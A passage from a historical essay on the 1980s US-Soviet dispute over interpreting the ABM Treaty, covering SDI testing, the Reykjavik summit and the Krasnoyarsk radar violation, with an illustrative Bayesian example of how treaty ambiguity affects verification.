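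Rhinelander also argued from Soviet interests. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at building conventional missile defences in large numbers, while the American advantage lay in new technology. He thought it would have been absurd for Moscow to accept a permanent ban on what it did well while leaving the United States free to develop what it did well. But the Soviet delegation did resist limits on new technology, which weakens his argument. Harbour attributes this resistance to concern about air defences rather than space lasers. Soviet officials feared that a vague ban on future systems would cover improvements to their anti-aircraft missiles. They dropped their objections to Article II soon after the Americans agreed to list the components, which made it clearer that the article did not cover air defences.

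### What the negotiators told each other

The critics' best evidence of Soviet consent is an exchange on 15 September 1971. The American draft of what became Article V mentioned "other devices". The Soviet delegation offered a text without those words, and Viktor Karpov, its negotiator on the article, said the new wording made them unnecessary. An American asked what the Soviet text covered. According to the documents Harbour quotes, Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". Nunn considered this an authoritative statement because the responsible Soviet official made it at a formal session held to settle the article.

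The words "any type" make it harder to believe Nitze's later suggestion that Karpov meant only new versions of the old technology, though they do not rule it out. A more serious problem is that the Soviet delegation kept objecting to limits on future systems after this exchange. Irish, who knew of the understanding only from Rhinelander's testimony, took those objections to mean that Moscow had rejected what its negotiators had provisionally accepted.

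Harbour and Nunn read them differently. In their account, the two sides had already dealt with mobile and space-based systems by the autumn, and the remaining dispute was over the ban on deploying new systems at fixed sites on land. This fits well with a December 1971 statement by another Soviet negotiator, Vadim Chilutsky, that the prohibition on space-based and other mobile systems was "adequate to cover the problem of future systems". He was using the Article V ban as a reason not to write another, which makes sense only if he thought Article V applied to new technology.

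In May 1972, Rhinelander recorded the American delegation's view that Article V covered mobile substitutes for the listed components, and he gave an airborne "killer" laser as an example.

### Thirteen years of practice

Neither country tested an exotic missile defence in space between 1972 and 1985, but as Sofaer pointed out, this proves little because neither could have done so. Official statements are therefore more informative than conduct. Every annual Arms Control Impact Statement that the executive branch sent to Congress from 1979 to 1985 followed the narrow interpretation. One applied the ban on space-based systems to directed-energy weapons "or any other technology". Nunn reported that Sofaer had not found a single official American statement from before October 1985 that expressly adopted the broad interpretation.

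The Soviet evidence is thinner. Harbour cites an April 1983 interview in which General Nikolai Chervov said that Article V banned defences using lasers and other new principles. But Reagan had announced SDI a month earlier, which gave Moscow an obvious reason to say so. Karpov had no such reason in 1976, when he opposed using the word "currently" during talks on another treaty. He explained that the word had suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no end date and the parties expected new kinds of system to emerge.

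The Republican staff thought that none of this was an agreed practice. They blamed the American statements on officials who had forgotten the failure of 1972 or wanted to reverse it. They also noted that the Soviet Union proposed a new treaty banning weapons in space in March 1985, and inferred that Soviet leaders did not think the ABM Treaty already banned them. This is weak evidence, since a new treaty can restate an old prohibition, and the proposal was not limited to missile defences.

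In early 1987 National Security Council staff told Reagan about a worse problem in the administration's own files, in a briefing paper printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987). In May 1985, five months before McFarlane's interview, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission had explained how the treaty applied to new technology in terms that "could be very damaging" to the new position. Harbour mentions reports that a Soviet delegate told the Commission the same month that neither side could test such technology in space. If those reports are right, both governments had taken the narrow view in the Commission shortly before the United States abandoned it.

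The White House staff understood the legal significance of the exchange. They wrote that later practice ranks "on a par" with the text and well above the negotiating record, on which the administration had mainly relied. At a meeting on 3 February, Weinberger dismissed the exchange as "loose conversation" and said that Ellis, the official responsible, "should be retired".

### What the Senate heard, and Sofaer's second study

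Nunn also examined what Nixon's officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, had testified that the military could look at futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". Laird had given the narrow interpretation in answer to a senator's question, as Shultz privately acknowledged in 1987. Nunn accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting these proceedings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*.

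Supporters of the broad interpretation replied that the most senior witnesses had been less specific. Secretary of State William Rogers, for instance, had written only that the treaty would not permit the *deployment* of a new kind of system. The Republican staff added that a witness's remarks to a committee cannot bind another country, and that the Senate had attached no condition to its approval. In the final debate only two of the senators who voted for the treaty mentioned its effect on developing new systems, and they disagreed about it.

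The staff had a point that statements by American officials in a Senate hearing are poor evidence of what the Soviet Union had agreed to. But Nunn was also raising a constitutional question. If a president could present a treaty to the Senate with one meaning and a later president could use secret records to adopt another, the Senate's consent would mean very little.

Sofaer agreed to reconsider, and in May 1987 Reagan sent Congress a new study of about 300 pages, which reached the same conclusion. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer conceded that the language "permits more than one plausible interpretation" and that the Nixon administration had misled the Senate by implying that the narrow one was right. He also identified and rejected a third reading, under which the parties could deploy new kinds of system as well as test them. Nitze,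 who appeared with him at the press conference, said that the Soviets "did not bind themselves to the narrow view". Almost no other former American negotiator supported the broad interpretation.

After this second study, Sofaer's case rested mainly on Soviet consent. That argument is still partly sound, because the Soviet delegation did refuse explicit language on new devices, and Karpov's answer is a weak basis for a permanent ban on a whole class of weapons. But doubt about what Moscow privately accepted does not establish that it accepted the opposite. Given that doubt, an interpreter has to return to the text and to later practice, and the narrow interpretation is stronger on both. Harbour reached the same conclusion after reading the declassified record, while acknowledging that it contains "genuine ambiguities". A competent lawyer could defend the broad interpretation, but the administration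 was by then claiming much more for it than that.

### The two governments change places

The briefing paper that Reagan received before the meeting of 3 February 1987 frankly describes how the dispute arose. The staff wrote that the United States had "argued vigorously" for the narrow interpretation during the negotiations and until shortly before October 1985. Most people believed that the Soviet Union had resisted it and had favoured the reading Washington now called correct. After SDI and a review of the record, the two governments' public positions "flip-flopped".

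The staff attributed the Soviet change to self-interest. Under the narrow interpretation, each side could develop and test new defences at fixed sites on land, which Moscow preferred, but not in space, where Washington hoped to put them. Self-interest explains the American change equally well, although the staff did not say so, because Washington wanted to restrict exotic defences in 1972 and to test them in 1985.

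This does not prove that either government was lying about the law. People tend to reread a contract when its terms begin to hurt them, and sometimes the new reading has merit. The State Department's minutes show that some officials at the meeting wanted to test the legal case, while others were impatient to move on. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, wanted to examine the new evidence about the Commission before going further. Shultz said that Sofaer was confident but needed time to prove the case. Weinberger saw no need "to spend 6 months working up good arguments". Edwin Meese, the attorney general, wanted to cut the legal study to three months and called for a "massive, big deal sales job". Even with a full transcript, an observer in Moscow would have had trouble telling whether the interpretation was sincere or a pretext.

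The administration had also changed the name of its position. In 1985 Reagan had called the broad interpretation "fully justified". By February 1987 the White House staff had begun calling it the "legally correct interpretation", or LCI, and the other the "restrictive interpretation". The new name was a stronger claim, because a reading can be justified while another remains reasonable, but if it is legally correct, the other must be wrong. Weinberger used this to press for immediate change, saying it would be "a monstrosity of logic" to follow the restrictive interpretation for years and switch later.

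The label was in use before the legal analysis was finished. On 2 February the State Department forwarded a memorandum by Sofaer, *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View*. In it, he told the White House that the analysis was "substantially advanced, but still incomplete" and that he wanted about six more months to study later practice and consult the Senate.

State had long insisted on the older wording, and Nitze gave a reason for it in *Broad Interpretation* in March 1987. Smith, Rhinelander and most senators judged the treaty by the general rules in the Vienna Convention, but Soviet officials had consistently said that they were bound only by obligations they had formally undertaken. Nitze drew on what he described as a long-standing argument that the United States should therefore not hold itself to a reading that Moscow would not have considered binding on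 itself. This justified Washington in adopting the broad interpretation, but it did not show that the treaty, properly read, had no other meaning. The department did not always keep to the older wording. At the February meeting, Shultz himself said that he supported "the LCI", though he wanted to persuade Congress before using it.

### A test redesigned to miss

By then the Pentagon had a particular weapon in mind, the space-based kinetic kill vehicle, a small rocket that would destroy a missile by colliding with it. Weinberger had proposed a first deployment that included 300 orbiting platforms, each armed with eight to ten of these rockets.

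In 1986 an SDI experiment called Delta 180 hit an object in orbit. Its designers had kept it within the narrow interpretation. The next experiment, Delta 181, was due in early 1988, and the Pentagon wanted it to include an interceptor fired in space at a target launched from the earth. That would have looked much more like shooting down a ballistic missile, the purpose of an ABM system under Article II.

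On 3 February Weinberger told Reagan that under the narrow interpretation Delta 181 would have to try for a near miss, which he called "a silly way to test". A week later he said that the experiment "was designed originally to be an intercept" and was "now redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. In Nitze's account, by contrast, the designers had worked within the narrow interpretation from the start and planned only sensor experiments, and the Pentagon now wished to add an interceptor. Both men agreed that the Pentagon wanted to attempt an intercept and that the narrow interpretation prevented it.

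The example made the drawback of the narrow interpretation easy to grasp. Other drawbacks were harder to find. White House staff complained that when they asked the Defense Department which necessary tests the treaty was blocking, they got "fairly general answers". Reagan had also ordered quarterly reports on the lost opportunities but had never received one.

### The chain of argument for an intercept

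It was unclear whether the broad interpretation would permit the Delta 181 intercept, though everyone in the February meetings assumed it would. The interpretation freed only systems based on other physical principles, and a kinetic kill vehicle is still a rocket. Holmes and Weinrod argued that it was nonetheless new because it used advanced infrared sensors and destroyed its target by impact, whereas the interceptors of 1972 relied on radar and nuclear warheads. But the treaty had no definition that would settle the point, as Sofaer had warned the White House in his February memorandum.

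Weinberger recognized the danger later that year. In the autumn of 1987 Weinberger, in *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems*, wrote that if these weapons did not rest on other physical principles, testing them in space would be illegal "under both interpretations". He asked for an opinion from Sofaer. In January 1988 Sofaer, in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs*, told Shultz that his view was "still uncertain". He also listed the conflicting positions that officials had already taken:

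- The SDI organization officially classed all kinetic weapons as new technology.
- Its director had testified that the space-based version was new technology but the ground-based one was not.
- An American ambassador had argued to the Soviets that an early ground-based version was not.
- Nitze maintained that the vehicle was simply a missile, and so fell under either Article V or Article VI.

Sofaer had decided one thing, which was that the United States had to discuss the matter with the Soviets in the Standing Consultative Commission.

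Nitze had worked through the problem in his March 1987 memorandum, after talking to Sofaer and to SDI's lawyers. To justify a Delta 181 intercept under the broad interpretation, the administration would have to make a series of judgments:

1. The vehicle is an "ABM interceptor missile". If it is any other kind of missile, Article VI forbids giving it the ability to counter strategic missiles. But interceptor missiles are on the Article II list, so Article V seems to ban testing one from a launcher in space.
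2. Its guidance uses other physical principles, because it homes in on infrared and ultraviolet radiation instead of using radar. Nitze found this reasonable but awkward. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, contended that the United States had evaluated the same technology in the early 1960s, in a project called BAMBI. And nobody was claiming an exemption for the infrared-guided interceptors that the country was then developing for launch from the ground.
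3. The new guidance makes the whole interceptor a "hybrid" component, which then counts as based on other physical principles.
4. Article VI does not apply to this hybrid. If the vehicle escapes Article V because it is not an ABM interceptor in the treaty's sense, it would seem to fall straight into the article on missiles that are not ABM interceptors. The Pentagon's answer was that the negotiators had meant Article VI to stop the upgrading of anti-aircraft weapons. Nitze replied that they had written it in broader terms.
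5. The launcher is a hybrid too, because it carries a new kind of sensor. Nitze pointed out that the sensor had to be somewhere, and that putting it on the launcher was "merely a convenience".

The first and fourth steps are in tension because the vehicle has to be an ABM interceptor to avoid Article VI but something else to avoid Article V. Nitze called the argument "less than conclusive", and the State Department's lawyers had not yet reviewed its last step.

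Some officials proposed to avoid the difficulty with "an interpretation broader than the broad interpretation". They argued that if any one component of a system used other physical principles, all its components did, and the main articles of the treaty applied to none of them. A single infrared sensor could then exempt the rocket and the launcher too. Nitze thought that one new component might change the character of a whole system, but that it was much harder to say that it changed the character of each part.

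Nitze tested the idea by applying it to the Soviet Union, which had a missile defence around Moscow that Americans called Galosh. The treaty limited its launchers, interceptors and radars. On that reading, if Soviet engineers changed only the final guidance of the Galosh interceptor to something based on other physical principles, Moscow could announce that the treaty's limits, apart from Agreed Statement D, no longer applied to any part of the system. Nitze asked whether Washington would consider that to be within the treaty, and wrote that "common sense would suggest the answer must be no."

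## How each side came to accuse the other of cheating, 1983 to 1989

Soviet leaders were attacking SDI before the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty in 1985. Four days after Reagan announced the programme in March 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to launch a nuclear first strike and then use defences to destroy whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. His remarks appear in *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* (ballistic missile defence).

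The fear was reasonable, because a partly effective missile defence could not stop a full-scale attack but might stop retaliation by the few missiles that survived a first strike. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that applied the same logic to Soviet defences. His study draws on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, which show what Soviet officials were telling each other.

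Soviet officials also had a legal complaint. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in *Pravda* that the treaty's ban on creating and testing space-based defences covered lasers and beam weapons.

In October, after the interview, Akhromeyev went further and called "any out-of-laboratory work" on space weapons impermissible, including work on separate assemblies and components, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Forces Chief Warns on 'Star Wars'*. Under the narrow interpretation, the ban began only at field testing, so he was claiming a broader ban than that interpretation supported. He argued that his limit was practical because satellites could see work outside a laboratory.

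The NATO allies had a different grievance. They had endorsed SDI research on the understanding, among other conditions, that it would conform to the ABM Treaty. If Washington could reinterpret the treaty, it could also change what the allies had agreed to support. A 1986 State Department paper traced the allies' conditions to a statement by the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, at Camp David.

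Ten NATO foreign ministers met in Brussels a week after the interview to discuss the coming Geneva summit. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Urge U.S. to Make New Arms Offer* describes their worry that the new reading might prevent any arms control agreement at the summit. Shultz assured them that the United States was keeping to "a relatively narrow interpretation". The British and West German governments were relieved, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl publicly endorsed the restrictive reading.

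The relief had ended by February 1987, when British, West German and Dutch leaders told two visiting American officials of their concern as Weinberger pressed Reagan to adopt the broad interpretation. The visitors then briefed NATO diplomats, one of whom told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Aides Reassure NATO Allies on Arms Plans*) that the Americans had "in no sense suggested that it was an open and shut case". The newspaper noted, however, that the administration's stated position was that the broad interpretation was legally correct.

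### What the Soviet Union was developing

Akhromeyev also denied in October 1985 that the Soviet Union had a programme for "creating space strike systems" or any plans like the American ones. Podvig's documents make this hard to accept. On 15 July the Soviet leadership had approved a large set of research and development programmes on a layered missile defence with elements on the ground and in space, so that the technology would be ready by 1995 if the country needed to deploy one.

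The decision grouped the work under two headings. D-20 covered ground-based defences, while SK-1000 covered space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project. SK-1000 included two research projects on weapons based on "other physical principles", a phrase from the treaty.

Most of the projects were older than SDI. According to Podvig, the defence industry used the American programme to win money and attention for them, despite official scepticism about the technology. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

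Akhromeyev's denial was misleading at best, because SK-1000 included studies of "space-strike weapons", the Soviet term for arms that attack targets on earth from space. In his defense, the July decision contained no commitment to deploy anything.

A secret programme did not in itself violate the treaty, which did not restrict research. Podvig describes only one of the new defences, the A-135 system around Moscow, as compliant. The other entries below apply the two American readings to the plans he describes.

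| Soviet project | Plan in 1985 | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | New interceptors and a new radar for the permitted site at Moscow | Allowed | Allowed |
| S-550 | Short-range interceptors, mobile or at least relocatable, with flight tests in 1990 | Bans testing a mobile version | Also bans it, because the components are traditional |
| Sambo | Defence of missile silos at very close range, apparently with metal rods | Allows tests at a fixed range; bans deployment away from Moscow | Same |
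| Beam weapons against missiles | Research, with first reports due in 1987–1989 | Allows research; bans testing in space | Allows research and testing in space; deployment needs agreement |
| Skif | A laser in orbit for attacking satellites | Not covered, unless it could also counter strategic missiles | Same |

The S-550 posed the clearest legal problem. It was a fairly conventional weapon, and neither reading of the treaty would have allowed the Soviet Union to test it in mobile form. A planned successor to the A-135 was also a problem, because its designers meant it to protect "main administrative centers and military objects" and the treaty allowed each country only one site. The exotic research, however, would have benefited from the broad interpretation that Soviet officials were denouncing.

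None of this had breached the treaty. Podvig does not list the S-550 among the projects that reached flight tests by 1990, and the Moscow system stayed within the limits. The July decision would have shown an American official that Soviet leaders were preparing for the treaty's collapse, but not that they were violating it.

### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the last session, both sides' drafts committed each country to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve its strategic weapons in the first five. The drafts differed on which weapons to eliminate in the second five years, but the leaders quickly got past this. When Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

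The two sides could not agree on what the treaty would allow in the meantime. The Soviet draft prohibited the testing in space of "all space components" of missile defence, and allowed research and testing only in laboratories. The American draft allowed whatever research, development and testing was "permitted by the ABM Treaty".

Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out any mention of laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said they had. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev objected that the American wording would let one side do such work "where it pleases" while claiming to obey the treaty. Reagan replied that the two governments had already acknowledged their difference over the treaty's meaning and that the difference was unimportant. He asked whether Gorbachev would turn down a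 historic opportunity "for the sake of one word".

Reagan also misdescribed the disagreement. In the American record, which the National Security Archive has also published, he said that there had always been a "liberal" interpretation and another that confined work "strictly to laboratories". But the narrow interpretation had always allowed outdoor tests at fixed sites on land. Neither leader proposed the narrow interpretation, though it was the obvious compromise between the two drafts.

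The two records even differ on Gorbachev's last offer. In the Soviet note-taker's record, he promised to sign within two minutes if Reagan would ban *tests* in space. In the American note-taker's, he asked for a ban on *research* in space, which would have been a much larger demand. In both records, the written Soviet text referred to testing.

Afterwards Shultz told reporters that Gorbachev had wanted to change the treaty, not interpret it. The Los Angeles Times inferred that Gorbachev had implicitly conceded that the existing text would not stop SDI. This does not follow, because a party that fears the other will exploit a clause has good reason to ask for a clearer one, even if it thinks the existing one already supports its position. Shultz was right, though, that a rule confining all work to laboratories would have gone beyond the narrow interpretation.

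Soviet officials soon suggested that they had meant something less strict. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* collects their remarks. Viktor Karpov, by then the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said that Moscow would accept the restrictive American reading if Washington abided by it. Roald Sagdeyev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, reportedly suggested that some tests could take place in orbit because scientists regarded manned space stations as laboratories. The CIA's analysts thought Moscow might be preparing to explore a compromise on testing.

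PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), a Russian account, names missile defence as the main reason that both the Geneva and Reykjavik summits failed. An agreed reading of the treaty might not have saved Reykjavik. Reagan had promised voters that he would not give up SDI, and Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States test it in space, so any clear rule would have disappointed one of them. But without the dispute over interpretation, both might have been able to sign a promise to obey the treaty. By 1986 Gorbachev had reason to think that such a promise would commit Reagan to very little.

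Gorbachev had implied that the Americans meant to evade the treaty. Reagan said outright that the Soviet Union was violating it and should knock down the Krasnoyarsk radar. He added that he would not mention the violations outside the room.

Soviet leaders then found that their own engineers were preparing a test of the kind they had tried to ban. Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for the anti-satellite laser, was due to release targets in orbit and track them with a radar and a low-power laser. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled these experiments, and Podvig thinks Reykjavik was probably the reason. The spacecraft launched without them in May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. He suggests this failure spared Moscow a diplomatic embarrassment.

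Two days after the summit, the Politburo had also ordered work on ways to defeat an American missile defence. The proposals included decoys, missiles with a shorter powered flight, and weapons to attack SDI's satellites. One package of anti-satellite projects would cost about five per cent as much as D-20 and less than one per cent as much as SK-1000. Podvig argues that these cheap countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions even though they had failed to restrict SDI.

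### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 an American satellite spotted a huge phased-array radar under construction in central Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. Under Article VI, new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 740 kilometres away, and the radar faced northeast across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

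The Americans raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. The Soviet delegation answered that it would track objects in space, which Agreed Statement F allowed. The Americans did not believe this. The radar resembled the Soviet Union's other new early-warning radars, its antennas had the right tilt for spotting missiles coming over the horizon, and it would fill a large gap in Soviet warning coverage. In 1984 Reagan formally declared the radar a violation.

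In October 1985, McFarlane announced the administration's looser reading of the ABM Treaty in an interview. Three weeks later, on 28 October, Reagan wrote to Thatcher that the Soviet Union had broken six arms control and other agreements, including the ABM Treaty (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, 1985).

Soviet officials knew that the accusation was correct. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced into the country (Katayev 1986). He also recorded that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for observing space, which was a pretext at least by then.

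The Soviet Union chose Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the analyst Michael Krepon draws on a book by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet arms control experts. The military needed a radar to cover the northeastern approaches. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction, so building at Krasnoyarsk was much easier. After a long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the illegal site. Savel'yev and Detinov call the economic rationale "the determining factor" and say nobody imagined the political trouble the choice would cause. Krepon adds that the cover story of satellite tracking was "not entirely false", since the radar could have done that too.

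Many Americans suspected something worse. In a letter to Reagan in 1988, twenty senators argued that the radar was probably meant to direct interceptors in a nuclear war. They pointed to its power and its position near missile fields, and calculated that siting it inland had reduced the Soviet Union's warning time by at least six minutes.

The senators were right that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty but, judging by the physical evidence, probably wrong about why. The radar reportedly worked at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern missile-defence radars, which made it less accurate and easy to blind with nuclear explosions. When Moscow let a congressional team visit in September 1987, the visitors found a shoddy building with ordinary windows, no protection against blast and an outside power supply.

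### The American charge and the broad interpretation

The charge was true, but the administration had made it harder to argue, as Nitze had warned McFarlane. Agreed Statement F does not specify where a space-tracking radar must be located. On a literal reading, a country could build one anywhere, even if it would also give excellent warning of missiles.

To rule this out, Washington had to argue from the purpose of the radar limits, which was to give each country years of warning before the other could set up a nationwide defence. The negotiators could hardly have intended an exemption for observing satellites to remove that warning. Nitze called this the "broader reading" of Agreed Statement F. The label is confusing because the same method of interpretation supports what became known as the narrow interpretation of the treaty.

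Under the broad interpretation, Washington no longer read Agreed Statement D in light of the treaty's purpose, and Soviet lawyers could ask why it still read Agreed Statement F that way. Moscow was inconsistent in the opposite direction, arguing from the treaty's purpose against American lasers and from the treaty's wording in defence of its own radar.

Katayev's note suggests that the American charge was somewhat stronger than Nitze feared. Katayev compared the direction of the antenna with the words of Article VI and saw that they conflicted, without discussing the treaty's purpose. If the radar was for early warning, the text alone was enough to show a violation. The Americans needed to argue from the treaty's purpose because they could not prove what the radar was for, and the people who could prove it insisted that it was for watching satellites.

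### Thule, Fylingdales and Gomel

The Soviet Union also had a complaint about radars. When the treaty was signed, the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England, and it was allowed to keep them. These radars used fixed antennas and rotating dishes. In July 1983 the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule, which began operating in 1987, and it later ordered another for Fylingdales.

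The Soviet government said these were new early-warning radars outside the national territory of the United States, which Article VI prohibited. The US government replied that it was modernising existing stations, which the treaty did not specifically restrict. The Soviets answered that phased arrays were a different technology, on which the treaty had placed special limits.

Both sides had a real case about the new American radars. Nobody disputed what the Americans were building, where or why. Three veterans of the American delegation, Smith, Rhinelander and Garthoff, thought the radars probably violated the treaty, while a fourth, Sidney Graybeal, defended the radars. The most awkward evidence for Washington came from the Air Force, which had told Congress in 1980 that it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty.

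The Soviet complaint looked like retaliation because Soviet delegates first raised it soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk, but the Air Force had also recently signed the contract for Thule. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States would give up both of its own. The United States refused to trade what it regarded as lawful radars for an unlawful one.

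Six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, reviewed the matter before the Washington summit of December 1987. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they recommended offering another mutual halt. As a last resort, they were prepared to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased and untrue, but did not say that about Krasnoyarsk or argue that the radar was legal.

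An inspection did little to resolve another of those accusations, because the dispute was over the meaning of "deploy". In 1987 Soviet workers took apart two radars at a missile-defence test range and moved some of the pieces to an electronics plant in Gomel. The treaty banned deploying such radars there but did not define the word. The United States accused the Soviet Union of starting an illegal deployment. The Soviets said the parts were for civilian use and invited the Americans to look. In December American inspectors reportedly found disassembled radars, as the Soviets had described, but the administration continued to call it a violation. The Soviet Union destroyed the parts a year later, still denying any wrongdoing.

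### Whether to declare a material breach

By the summer of 1988 Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach", which would entitle the United States to suspend the treaty. Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, set out the options in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* for a meeting on 6 July.

All the agencies agreed that the radar limits were essential to the treaty because they guaranteed years of warning. Most thought that Krasnoyarsk met the definition, since construction had already used up some of that time. The doubters pointed out that the United States had known about the radar for years, and that the Soviets appeared to have stopped work and had hinted they might take it down.

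The harder question was whether declaring a material breach would do any good. Supporters considered it the only honest course. They asked what a later administration would do about a less obvious violation if this one would not call such a plain one a material breach. Opponents noted that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. If Reagan claimed the right to suspend it and then did nothing, he might look weak. He might also seem to be trying to escape the treaty before leaving office, and Congress might respond with a law to keep the country in it. After three years of argument over the broad interpretation, it would have been easy to suspect him of wanting to leave the treaty.

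Later that month Karpov publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. He still insisted that the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

Karpov was franker in private, over lunch with William Burns, the director of the American arms control agency, at the treaty's five-year review in Geneva in August. According to Burns's account, relayed in White House messages in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Karpov said Moscow recognized that the radar was "in the wrong location". He proposed fitting baffles so that it could track only satellites, and later suggested that the two countries run it together. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and asked the Americans, if the Soviet Union gave way,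 not to "rub its nose in it".

Burns rejected anything short of demolition, and the review ended on 31 August without an agreement. The American statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), called the unfinished radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States also said it might yet declare a material breach, and that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down. That condition was now delaying a treaty to cut the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

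The next month Shevardnadze proposed turning the site into a space centre. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz that any solution had to remove the early-warning capability and restore the years of delay that the negotiators of 1972 had counted on. Both antennas and their buildings would therefore have to go, but the power supply and other support structures might stay. These requirements applied the treaty's purpose to a list of objects that could be destroyed and that inspectors could check.

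### Shevardnadze's admission

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the whole station without conditions. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he called for more openness and said it was important to admit and correct mistakes.

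Shevardnadze also said that the leaders had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, implying that the military had misled them. This may be partly true, since Ustinov died in 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. But Katayev had recorded the violation inside the Central Committee nearly three years before the speech, and Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper that left the radar undefended. At best, the leaders kept up the public denial long after they had good reason to doubt it.

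Shevardnadze argued that the admission would help the Soviet Union by giving it "the legal and moral right" to demand a clear answer about the American stations in Greenland and England. The admission also deprived SDI's supporters of a useful argument. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that Krasnoyarsk had strengthened the case that Soviet violations compelled the United States to build its own defences.

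### How a second reading changes the odds

A government watching a rival usually sees only a sign of a violation, such as a large radar far from the border, and has to estimate how likely it is that the rival is cheating. That likelihood depends heavily on how often an honest country would produce the same sign. The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or the Soviet Union.

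Suppose that 10 per cent of countries in some treaty cheat, and that a cheat produces the suspicious sign 90 per cent of the time. The treaty's wording is ambiguous, and some honest countries read it in a way that allows the conduct in question, so 30 per cent of honest countries produce the sign too. If the wording were clear, only 3 per cent would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a country showing the sign is cheating is

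P(cheat | sign) = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × h)

where h is the share of honest countries that produce the sign. It is easier to follow with 1,000 countries:

| | Ambiguous wording (h = 30%) | Clear wording (h = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats who show the sign | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest countries that show it | 270 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Chance that a country showing it is cheating | 90 ÷ 360 = 25% | 90 ÷ 117 = 77% |

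An analyst who has never noticed that the wording is ambiguous might assume that only 3 per cent of honest countries would behave this way, and so conclude that there is a 77 per cent chance the rival is cheating. The correct figure is 25 per cent. The analyst has the right facts about the radar and has done the arithmetic correctly, but wrongly assumes that every honest government reads the treaty the way the analyst's does.

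Ambiguity also protects cheats. Both columns contain 90 cheats, who behave in exactly the same way. Under the clear wording, a government that acts only when cheating is more likely than not would confront all 90, along with 27 innocent countries. Under the ambiguous wording it would confront nobody, because three-quarters of the countries showing this sign are honest, as each cheat could truthfully point out. A government that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to keep a second reading plausible, much as Soviet officials did when they kept talking about satellites.

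The solution is to look for further evidence that would be unlikely if the country were honest. Suppose a second, independent sign appears in 60 per cent of the cheats that showed the first sign, but in only 2 per cent of the honest countries that did. Of the 90 cheats, 54 would show both signs, compared with about 5 of the 270 honest countries, and the chance of cheating would rise from 25 to about 91 per cent. At Krasnoyarsk, the tilt of the antennas and the gap in Soviet warning coverage were evidence of this kind, because a country that only wanted to watch satellites would have had little reason for either.

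## Attempts to settle the dispute, 1987 to 2002

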